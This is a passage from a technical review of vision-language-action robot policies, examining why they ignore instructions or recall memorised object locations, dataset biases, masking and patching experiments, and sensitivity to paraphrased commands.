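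*LangForce* also tries to measure *H*(ℓ | *v*) on LIBERO-Goal by having trained policies predict the instruction from the image. The ordinary policy's error was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and that of a policy trained with the LangForce method was 9.47. Lian and colleagues read the higher number as a sign that their method preserves a healthy uncertainty about the task. This can't be right, because *H*(ℓ | *v*) is a property of the dataset, which a training method can't change. The errors are also too large to be uncertainty about the task. Goal has ten instructions, so a model that knew them and guessed evenly would have an error of 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. An error of 8.51 nats per token means that the model can no longer predict even the standard opening words. The measurement mainly reflects how badly both models had lost the ability to produce these sentences,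 rather than how much the image reveals.

### Why training tends to find the shortcut

The bound shows that a policy can ignore language with very little increase in loss, but it doesn't show that a trained policy will do so. If the instruction adds any information about the movement, a policy that uses it can reach a lower loss, so training favors using it, at least weakly. If the instruction adds none, policies that use language and policies that ignore it can fit the data equally well, and which kind training produces depends on the network and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues observe that a vision-only policy is simpler and conclude that training will produce one, but they don't prove this.

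The real-robot experiments by Fang and colleagues show why this explanation needs more support. With two alternatives in a scene, their training data, with its 20-to-1 imbalance, leaves about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. π0.5 nearly always reached for the correct drinks can but usually reached for the wrong cup. If the imbalance was about the same in both scenes, the bound can't explain the difference. The cans were probably easier because Sprite and Fanta look different and both would have appeared in the VLM's web data, whereas the cups differed only in position.

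So how easy each pattern is to learn matters, as well as the loss that remains once it is learned. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones (simplicity bias). *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument about scale, using a linear model that predicts the movement as a weighted sum of its inputs. When the weights start at zero, each one at first grows in proportion to the covariance between its input and the movement. Covariance increases with the input's range, so the weight on an input with a wider range grows faster at first, even if another input predicts the movement just as well.

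A small made-up example shows the effect. Let the correct movement be +1 or −1, let the instruction be the same number, and let the scene be +3 or −3, always with the matching sign. The scene's weight grows three times as fast as the instruction's. Training ends with a weight of 0.1 on the instruction and 0.3 on the scene, which predicts every movement perfectly:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1$$

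Nine tenths of the prediction comes from the scene. If this model is given the instruction +1 in the scene −3, it predicts 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is close to the old task. Its training loss was zero, so more training on the same data would not have changed the model.

If 5% of the demonstrations in each scene show the other task, the best weights are 1 for the instruction and 0 for the scene, so the model should learn to follow language completely. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, removes the last part of the error more than 50 times as slowly as it learns the main pattern. A short training run could easily stop before the exceptions have had much effect.

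Real policies are not linear and don't start from zero, so these numbers are only an illustration. Xing and colleagues report that in a large collection of robot data, instructions from different sources lie closer together than images do, as their argument requires. However, they measured the two distances in the representations of different pretrained networks, so the distances aren't directly comparable.

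The action expert may make the problem worse. The backbone starts with some ability to connect words and images, but the action expert usually starts from random weights and learns only from robot data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that this biases training towards the vision-only solution, and that the resulting errors then damage the backbone's language abilities. Their mathematical argument is the same bound as before, which supports the existence of the shortcut, but the claim about random starting weights depends on experiments.

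### Datasets made of separate pieces

Even a robot dataset with thousands of tasks in hundreds of places may let a policy guess the instruction from the scene, if each task appears in only a few of those places. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million demonstrations, combines data that many laboratories recorded independently. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its datasets, a selection that developers have used to train several well-known policies. Of the 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset, and most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The images also form separate clusters, with little overlap between different laboratories' scenes.

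A policy can often recognise which dataset a scene comes from by how it looks, which narrows the possible tasks to a few. In SimplerEnv, Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in the RT-1 data.

Their theory treats the collection as a mixture of two datasets. Let *u* be something that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and *v* something that doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Here *v* is only the viewpoint and not the whole image. If the two datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and the two factors are independent within each dataset, the normalised mutual information between them is

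$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* adds up the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within both datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the result is a third. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a scene belongs to, but it leaves four tasks open, and the policy needs two bits from somewhere else to choose among them.

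Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for datasets that overlap. The limit is wrong because it falls to zero whenever both datasets contain the same tasks and viewpoints, whatever the proportions. Suppose 95% of the first dataset shows task 1 and 95% of it comes from viewpoint 1, while the second dataset is equally skewed towards task 2 and viewpoint 2. Both datasets contain both tasks and both viewpoints, but the viewpoint still carries about 0.55 bits of information about the task. Sharing tasks between datasets weakens the shortcut only to the extent that the datasets share them evenly.

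The experiments are more convincing than the formula. In simulated LIBERO-Spatial scenes, Xing and colleagues removed one of the two bowls and built two groups of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl positions. They then tested the policies on bowl positions from one group with camera angles from the other. In the most fragmented conditions, all the policies, including π0 despite its large-scale pretraining, failed every time and used the camera angle to decide how to act. Widening the range of camera angles within each group, or moving the two ranges closer together, weakened the shortcut in all three policies tested. With more variety, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place, but they began to complete the task only when variety increased further.

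With one bowl in view, a policy could have succeeded in this experiment by looking for the bowl and ignoring the instruction. The failures therefore involve more than language, and they show that training can link a movement to an irrelevant feature of the image even when the instruction and the visible bowl both indicate the right place.

More variety can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, dropped to zero on the swapped combinations, because each new viewpoint identified a task. Some real datasets have the same flaw. In one Berkeley dataset, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In Language Table, by contrast, the lighting changed occasionally but independently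 of the task, so it offered no shortcut.

Xing and colleagues repeated the main experiment on a real arm with two cameras and two objects. The policy, π0, learned to move one object using images from the left camera and the other using images from the right camera. The similar set-up they describe in detail had 20 demonstrations per task, with both objects on the table throughout. When they asked for each object from the other camera's viewpoint, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials. Raters watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for an attempt at the right task. The average score was 0.6.

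The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the shortcut score fell to 0. The test was small, and the extra data may have helped in other ways. But each of the original objects still appeared from only one camera, so the policy had not memorised the missing combinations. Each camera view now came with two possible instructions, and the policy had to use the words to choose between them.

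This is good evidence that correlations in the data can cause a policy to ignore its instruction. As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify which correlations matter in Open X-Embodiment as a whole. A policy pretrained on a million demonstrations might rely on backgrounds, camera angles, the type of robot arm, or some untested combination.

### The language in the instructions

The instructions are also repetitive. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audited the text in LIBERO and four datasets from Open X-Embodiment. RT-1 has only 577 distinct instructions, with a vocabulary of 49 words. ALFRED, an older household benchmark, has about 126,000 distinct instructions and a vocabulary of 2,627 words.

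The audit reports that fewer than 2% of the instructions in these datasets are unique. For BRIDGE, the original and smaller version of BridgeData V2, the figure is 1.4%. Wanna and colleagues attribute the repetition to operators performing the same task many times. That would be a fair description if they had counted each demonstration once, but they seem to have counted RT-1's instructions once per time step, so that a single demonstration of 43 steps contributes 42 repeats. They list over 3.7 million sentences for RT-1, while TensorFlow's catalogue entry, *fractal20220817 data*, gives 87,212 demonstrations. A *dataset statistics* file on Hugging Face gives 3,786,400 time steps for the same number of demonstrations.

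BRIDGE has the same problem. The audit lists over 864,000 sentences for it, about 30 times the 28,935 demonstrations in the TensorFlow catalogue. But LIBERO's total of about 6,500 matches its 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The table counts every dataset by demonstration.

| Dataset | Distinct instructions | Vocabulary (words) | Distinct share in the audit | Distinct share per demonstration |
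|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1,189 | 1.4% | About 40% |
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

RT-1 remains extremely repetitive, but BRIDGE looks far more varied. Its share of distinct instructions is about the same as the 39.4% that Wanna and colleagues report for SCOUT, a collection of natural human-robot conversations that they use as an example of varied language. The counts of distinct instructions and words are safer to cite because they don't depend on how often each one repeats.

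The datasets vary enormously by those counts. Language Table, in which people describe how to push coloured blocks around a table, has 127,370 distinct instructions. It probably accounts for most of the 182,158 tasks that Xing and colleagues counted, which would explain why that total is so large even though most datasets have fewer than ten. But its instructions use only 928 different words, fewer than BRIDGE's.

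The combinations of verbs and objects are also limited. In RT-1, operators often pick up the banana but never move it near another object, and they knock over cans but hardly anything else. Across the datasets, most objects appear with fewer than ten verbs. If a banana only appears with "pick", a policy that has identified the banana can choose the action without using the verb. Wanna and colleagues suggest that gaps like these could teach a policy to ignore parts of the command.

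The commands rarely contain negation or conditionals. The audit's introduction puts negation, as in "the apple that is not rotten", at under 1% of commands in every dataset, and the detailed results put negation and conditionals at under 2%. Instructions with several steps are more common, especially in LIBERO.

Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show that any of this causes policies to ignore language, because they examined only the text of the instructions, without the accompanying images or movements, and trained no policies. Finding the cause would require an experiment like the one with the camera angles, but training policies on the same demonstrations with more or less varied instructions.

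Whether a policy needs language depends on whether the same scene appears with different instructions, not on how many distinct instructions the dataset contains. A policy trained on 10,000 instructions, each for a different scene, would need them much less than one trained on LIBERO-Goal, which has ten instructions for the same scene.

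## Ignoring the instruction and using it to recall a memorised location

A policy can depend on its instruction to choose a task without using it to locate objects. In the LIBERO-Object demonstrations of fetching the butter, for example, the butter is always in the same place. A policy can learn either to look for the butter or to go to that place whenever the instruction mentions butter, and both strategies fit the demonstrations equally well. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* derives for flow matching that if the instruction nearly determines the demonstrated path, a policy can fit the data by recalling that path, without determining what the current scene requires.

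When an arm reaches for the wrong object, the policy may therefore be using either a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these shortcuts by running six policies through two simulated tests and recording where the gripper first closed.

### Two tests and three destinations

The relocation test swaps the requested object with another one and keeps the instruction the same. If the butter has moved, a policy with either shortcut still goes to where the butter stood in the demonstrations, because the scene still looks like the butter scene and the instruction still mentions butter. The test can show that a policy isn't looking for the object, but not which shortcut it uses.

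The new-request test keeps the butter scene but asks for a different object in it, such as the orange juice. In training, the orange juice had its own task and its own location, which a different object occupies in the butter scene. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore goes to the butter, while one that uses the instruction to recall a memorised location goes to where the orange juice was in training.

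| Policy | Butter moved, butter requested | Butter scene unchanged, orange juice requested |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a scene shortcut | Where the butter used to stand | Where the butter stands |
| Uses an instruction shortcut | Where the butter used to stand | Where the orange juice stood in its own task |
| Finds the named object | Where the butter is now | Where the orange juice is now |

Both tests use the same five LIBERO-Object scenes, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that the three destinations in the last column all differ.

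### Where six policies go

The table shows the percentage of trials in which the gripper first closed at each place. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA each had 100 trials per test, and the others had 200. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates movements as a sequence of tokens.

| Policy | Relocation: training location | Relocation: moved object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training location | New request: requested object |
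|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA follow the scene and ignore the instruction. The instruction almost completely determines where π0 and π0-FAST go, but they use it to recall a memorised location and never reach the object it names. π0.5 mostly does the same, though it sometimes finds an object that has moved. Judged by success rates alone, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 would appear to ignore the instruction equally.

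A policy can even pass a counterfactual test by going to a memorised location. Zhang and colleagues also ran new requests in all ten Object scenes, with 50 trials per scene. π0 and π0-FAST closed on the requested object in all 50 trials that asked for the alphabet soup in the cream cheese scene, and in none of the other 450. The researchers had left this scene out of their set of five, and by their selection rules the only possible reason is that the soup was already at its training location.

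OpenVLA-OFT's scene shortcut doesn't depend on having seen only the Object suite, where the scene always identifies the task. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA versions in the table were trained on that suite alone, which might have caused the split between policies. But a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites closed its gripper on that same alphabet soup in 0 of 50 trials, even though recalling the soup's location would have been enough.

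It is less certain which shortcut dominates in π0.5. When Jiang and colleagues requested other objects in the Object scenes, π0.5 approached the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials, which looks like a scene shortcut. Part of the difference comes from how LIBERO-Object is built. Its ten targets share only two training locations, and the distances Zhang and colleagues report imply that two of the five alternative objects in each scene had the same training location as the original target. Both shortcuts predict the same movement for those requests. Jiang and colleagues illustrate one of these requests, in which the robot is asked for BBQ sauce and takes the tomato sauce.

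But that overlap can't account for the whole result. A pure instruction shortcut would lead to the original target in 40% of trials, not 86.5%, and would often lead to a third object, an outcome Jiang and colleagues almost never saw. The disagreement remains unexplained, but π0.5 most likely uses both shortcuts, in proportions that depend on the test. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* supports this reading with 381 trials of π0.5 across the four LIBERO suites, each with a changed scene or instruction. On Long, the arm usually repeated the scene's original task, but on Goal it often performed a different task from its training. It moved without a coherent plan in only 4% of all trials.

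### How far the object has moved

A policy that takes an instruction shortcut chooses an object by its memorised location, but can still use vision to guide the last part of the reach. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, π0.5 usually adjusted when the target moved by 10 cm, but often went to the old location when two objects swapped places. In nine further trials, the objects swapped places and then the one now in the target's old location shifted slightly. The arm went to that object's shifted position in all nine, although the instruction named the other object.

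Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of distance in LIBERO-Goal by moving a bowl, a cream cheese box and a wine bottle to new positions and leaving their original positions empty. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the gripper first closed on the moved object.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
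| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A benchmark that moves objects only a few centimetres will therefore miss most of the problem. Factors other than distance also matter. The groups contain different objects, and three of the four short moves involve the cream cheese. π0.5 reached the wine bottle in 70% of trials at one position 41.5 cm away, but never reached the cream cheese at 26.9 cm.

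Real robots also have trouble with moved objects. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on a UR5e, an industrial arm, when objects were in positions absent from its training. The success rate doesn't show where the arm went in the other 37 trials, so the failures can't be attributed to ignoring the instruction or to recalling a memorised location. The tests that distinguish these two shortcuts have been run only in simulation, with one type of arm.

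### Attention follows the moved object

π0.5 might miss moved objects because it can't tell where they are. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to each patch of the main camera's image, before and after the object moves. In PaliGemma, the VLM from which all three π policies started, this attention follows the object. Of the three, only π0.5 kept the pattern after training on robot data. When the wine bottle moved, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%.

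Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. For the other four policies measured, attention to the named object was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. π0 and π0-FAST had lost the pattern before they trained on LIBERO, so LIBERO's demonstrations did not cause the difference.

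In the new-request scenes, π0.5's attention from the object's name was also strongest on the requested object, at 4.5 times the average, compared with 2.3 times for whatever stood at that object's training location. The arm still went to the training location in 78.5% of trials and to the requested object in 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch "Seeing Is Not Reaching".

Attention is indirect evidence of seeing, because it shows which patches a token takes information from, but not what that information is or whether the robot's movements depend on it. A second measurement adds a little evidence. In π0.5, changing only the object's name in the instruction altered the image tokens on the two named objects 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those elsewhere. In π0, the same change altered the tokens on those objects only about half as much as the others. So in π0.5 the name affects the representation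 of the right part of the image.

This doesn't hold for every object. The name "BBQ sauce" draws no more attention to the BBQ sauce than other names do, so π0.5 may be unable to match the name to the bottle. BBQ sauce is therefore a poor example to support Jiang and colleagues' general claim that attention stays on the original object.

### Masking the routes from words to movements

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the movements use this information by blocking each of the two routes through which words affect movements in π0.5. The image route runs through the image tokens, and the direct route runs from the instruction to the action tokens. To block a route, they set the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

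If π0.5 can locate the moved object but does not use that information, masking the image route should make no difference. If the direct route carries a memorised location, masking it should help. The table shows counts from 200 trials of the relocation test per condition. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object at another task's training location, where a policy might go from memory, so the first column excludes those closures.

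| Masked route | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its training location | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Masking the image route eliminated the correct reaches, and masking the direct route more than doubled them. The instruction therefore helps π0.5 find the object through the image route, but also sends the arm to the object's old location through the direct route. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave similar results, with correct reaches falling from 35 to 0 when the image route was masked and rising to 71 when the direct route was masked. Successes outnumber correct reaches because successes are counted in all five tasks. The two masks later became the basis of Pathway-Separated Guidance, a run-time correction.

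In the last row, both routes are masked, so the instruction can't affect the movements. The gripper still closed at the training location in 86 trials, which the two opposing effects don't explain. The scene alone must have led it there, so the instruction shortcut is only part of what goes wrong in π0.5.

The mask had almost no effect in familiar scenes. With every object in its usual place, π0.5 still closed on the requested object in 199 of 200 trials when the direct route was blocked, and in 213 of 250 when the image route was blocked. In these scenes, finding the object and remembering its location lead the policy to the same place, so it needs only one of them, and success on a standard benchmark doesn't show which one it used.

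π0 gained nothing from either mask. With the direct route blocked, it closed at the training location in 198 of 200 relocation trials. Removing a shortcut can only help a policy that has something better to fall back on.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the image tokens in π0.5 attend to the real instruction, a request for the orange juice, while the action tokens attended to an instruction for a second object. The gripper closed at the second object's training location in 16 of 50 trials, and never did so when the action tokens had the real instruction or none. This is direct evidence that the route from the instruction to the action tokens can carry a memorised location, although it comes from one pair of objects.

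### What masking can and can't establish

Blocking connections, like blanking the instruction, puts a network in a condition it was not trained on, so a collapse in performance may reflect damage to the network rather than missing information. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) masked similar connections in π0.5 on the original LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates (%) over 200 trials per suite.

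| Blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens attending to the instruction | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Image and instruction tokens attending to each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

With the direct route blocked on Goal, π0.5 still chose correctly among ten tasks in the same scene, so the image tokens alone can carry enough of the instruction. This agrees well with the results above. But on Long, success was 0% with one set of connections blocked and 71.5% with more blocked, which lost information can't explain. In the 0% case, the action tokens were probably attending to instruction tokens so unlike those in training that the policy did better without them.

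Shi and colleagues warn that a knockout shows only what a network needs under that intervention. The rise from 29 to 64 correct reaches is therefore more convincing than the fall from 29 to 0, since damaging the network can easily stop the arm from finding an object but rarely helps it find one.

The two-route picture also doesn't apply to every VLA. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so the instruction can't influence the actions through the image tokens. When Shi and colleagues stopped OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to the text, success fell to 0% on all four suites.

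### Why decodable information need not control the arm

The classifiers of Jiang and colleagues, which identified the requested object almost perfectly while the arm went elsewhere, show that information is present in a network. They don't show that the network uses it. Suppose a policy has two internal numbers, *h*₁ for the requested object and *h*₂ for the scene's usual target, and computes its movement as

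$$a = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

Because a classifier learns its own weights, it can identify the requested object from *h*₁ with perfect accuracy even if *w*₁ is zero, in which case changing *h*₁ will never affect the arm's movement. If *w*₁ is small, a new request will shift the predicted movement slightly without changing where the arm ends up. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of using a classifier.

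They also estimated how much each input contributes to π0.5's movements through attention. They put the instruction's share at 26–28% on LIBERO and about 10% on a real robot, and describe this as a weak contribution that accompanies the failure. But their measure counts any information that image tokens have absorbed from the instruction as part of the image's share, so the instruction's share covers only its direct influence through attention. Masking that direct route made π0.5 more accurate when objects had moved, so a larger share would not necessarily be better.

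Finding out what a network uses requires changing its internal state and watching the movement. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, did this by activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another. They measured the effect on the arm's predicted path as

$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_{o},\; \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{o} \rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{o} \rVert^2}$$

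where τ*ₒ* is the original path, τ_patch is the path after copying, and τ_ref is the path when the instruction asks for the other object in the same scene. *E* is 0 if the copied state has no effect in that direction and 1 if it redirects the arm completely.

For example, suppose the first run has an apple on the left, a banana on the right, and the instruction to pick up the apple. In the second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the target is also on the left. Copying the noun's token from an early layer of the second run into the first sends the arm to the right, where the first scene's banana is, so at that depth the token determines which object the arm goes to. Copying text tokens from later layers has almost no effect, because both targets are on the left. When the targets are on different sides, copying these later tokens redirects the arm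 even if the instructions are identical, so the tokens contain a location taken from the image.

Swann and colleagues found this change from object to location in π0.5 and in two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In a late layer, a classifier may still read "banana" from the instruction's tokens, even though only the location affects the movement by that point.

The finding also complicates the masking experiment. In π0.5, both image tokens and later text tokens can carry the target's present location, and masking the direct route removes access to the text tokens. The direct route can therefore carry the present location as well as memorised ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't completely separate the two influences. The patching evidence covers only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and only the first moment of each trial.

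*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports a cruder intervention that lasted for whole trials. At every step, the experimenters replaced the internal state that π0.5's action tokens attend to with one computed from another task's instruction and starting image. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none without the replacement. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. Neither policy ever completed the other task, because the replacement also cut off its view of the current scene. The new state included both the other task's instruction and its image, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two redirected the arm.

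## Sensitivity to wording

A policy that uses its instruction to recall a task must first recognise the instruction, but people rarely repeat a training sentence word for word. A paraphrase changes the wording without changing the task. For example, "turn on the cooktop" paraphrases "turn on the stove" if only one appliance in the scene fits either name.

Published results on paraphrased instructions seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording barely lowers success in most LIBERO suites, and Fei and colleagues found it less harmful than most other changes they tested. But in Kim and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Para, success fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points across all seven policy configurations.

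Most of the difference comes from the scenes. LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to know which task to do. In the other suites, the scene can reveal the task, so a policy can succeed even if it misreads or ignores a paraphrase.

Outside LIBERO, too, a policy can look robust to paraphrasing because it ignores language. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh et al., 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining, on 28 simulated tasks. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered ACT's score by less than one point, but so did replacing them with random words or another task's instructions, or removing them. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the text. Paraphrasing lowered π0.5's score by 19 points on one-armed tasks and 24 on two-armed ones.

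If ACT needs no instruction, the images must be enough to identify most of these tasks. π0.5 still did much worse with a paraphrase, so the scenes don't fully explain the effect of wording. Unfamiliar text probably disrupts π0.5's movements even when the model doesn't need the text to choose a task, as blank instructions did on LIBERO. π0.5 was also already weak on these tasks, with average success rates of 21.2% and 12.6% on the two sets.

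### Synonyms for objects do the most damage

Kim and colleagues built LIBERO-Para by rewriting the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions in two ways. They changed the object's name, with a synonym or an added word ("gas stove"), and how the sentence asks for the action, with synonyms, adverbs, extra clauses, polite requests, questions or hints. Three types of object change, ten types of action change and their 30 combinations make 43 types, most with about 100 sentences.

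A language model wrote the paraphrases, so Kim and colleagues asked 15 people whether each paraphrase in a sample of 205 would lead to the same behaviour as the original. A majority accepted 204 of them, and at least 12 of the 15 people accepted 183. The doubtful cases were mostly indirect requests.

The table gives success rates (%) in simulation. VLA-Adapter is a small policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has a design similar to π0.5.

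| Policy | Original wording | All paraphrases | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
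| π0.5, backbone frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

Replacing the object's name lowers success far more than rewording the rest of the instruction. In the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, a stove is always called "the stove", and the instructions differ mainly in their nouns. A policy that matches familiar nouns to familiar tasks would do well in training but fail when the stove is called a "cooktop". Noun matching would also explain why contradictory instructions, which kept the correct nouns, hardly affected success.

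Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't help, presumably because the extra tasks included no new names for the same objects. Freezing π0.5's backbone made the results worse, although it might have been expected to preserve what the model had learned about synonyms.

Policies also fail more often when requests are indirect. Average success across the seven configurations was 82.7% when the action part of the sentence stayed the same and about 48% when it became a question or a hint. The worst combination, a hint with a common synonym for the object, averaged 30.4%. The arm's paths showed that most failures on LIBERO-Para came from choosing the wrong task.

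Some policies are much more sensitive to wording than others. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reworded object names in 13 LIBERO tasks as part of a test of whether policies adapt to an object's weight. With the weight unchanged, the new names cut SmolVLA's success rate from 71% to 20% or less, while π0.5 stayed within five percentage points of its original rate.

### The PRIDE score

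A success rate counts "carefully turn on the stove" the same as "Is the range hot yet?", though the second is much further from the training sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced PRIDE, a score that gives more credit for success on more distant paraphrases. The distance of a paraphrase is

$$PD = 1 - \big(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\big)$$

*S_K* measures how well the paraphrase preserves the meaning of the original's content words. It uses a language model's word representations to find each word's closest match in the paraphrase, then averages the similarities. *S_T* compares the grammar of the two sentences by counting the edits that turn one sentence's parse tree into the other's. The weight α is normally 0.5.

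For "turn on the stove" and "turn on the range", *S_K* is 0.66 and *S_T* is 0.62, so

$$PD = 1 - (0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.5 \times 0.62) = 0.36$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the share of the total distance that the policy covers:

$$\text{PRIDE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i y_i\, PD_i}{\sum_i PD_i}$$

Here *y_i* is 1 if the policy succeeds on paraphrase *i* and 0 if it fails. "Carefully turn on the stove" has a distance of 0.06 and "Is the range hot yet?" has a distance of 0.65. A policy that succeeds on the adverb and the synonym but fails on the question has a success rate of 67% on these three sentences and a PRIDE score of 39. The gap between success rate and PRIDE score is smaller on the real benchmark. π0.5 has a success rate of 71.4% and a PRIDE score of 65.4, while VLA-Adapter, which succeeds mainly on the easy paraphrases, has a success rate of 46.3% and a PRIDE score of 36.1.

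The worked pair also shows a weakness. "Turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" have the same grammar, so *S_T* should be 1, but the parser probably parsed "on the range" as a location. Other object synonyms have an average grammatical distance of only 0.05 to 0.07, so errors this large must be rare. Overall, PRIDE does track difficulty, since success falls as distance rises for every policy, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88.

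### One word at a time

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for the smallest changes to an instruction that affect a policy's success. In simulated LIBERO scenes, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 trials with "switch on the stove" and in one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate". Changing "plate" to "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

In SimplerEnv, a version of π0 trained on Bridge data reacted to some wording changes in ways that are hard to explain by their meaning. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 points. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the success rate by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

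Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 and called a difference significant at p < 0.05, without correcting for multiple comparisons. They estimate that chance alone would produce about 21 such results. Individual differences near their 18-point minimum could therefore be due to chance, but the stove result, a drop from 50 successes to one, is too large for that to be plausible.

The overall pattern is also well supported on tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, where 44% of the pairs differed significantly. On other LIBERO tasks, only 5% did, about what we would expect by chance.

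Convoluted "adversarial" rewordings also reduced success much more on fine-tuned tasks than on others. They lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on ten fine-tuned tasks. On 18 tasks outside the fine-tuning data, success was 52% with the standard instruction, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with adversarial ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it has been trained to.

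Wording probably matters for some tasks outside fine-tuning, even though typical rewordings make no difference on average. In an oracle phrase search for the best wording of each task, a VLM proposed 16 rewordings in each of three rounds, using the success rates from earlier rounds. The best wordings raised success on these tasks from 52% to 66%, measured on new object layouts.

With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose nouns all appear in the Bridge training language than on tasks with new nouns, which looks like a failure to generalise. With the best phrases found by the search, the difference fell to 3 points. π0 was therefore physically able to do many of the "new" tasks, but the standard instructions were a poor way to ask for them. The comparison covers only 12 tasks. The search also needs many trial runs of each task, so it is more useful for measuring the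 problem than for solving it.

### Whether the meaning survives inside the network

The failures could arise because the backbone doesn't understand the paraphrase, or because the action network can't use what the backbone produces. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue for the second explanation. They ran VLA-Adapter with a paraphrase but, just before the last block of the action network, replaced the backbone's output with its output for the original sentence. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%.

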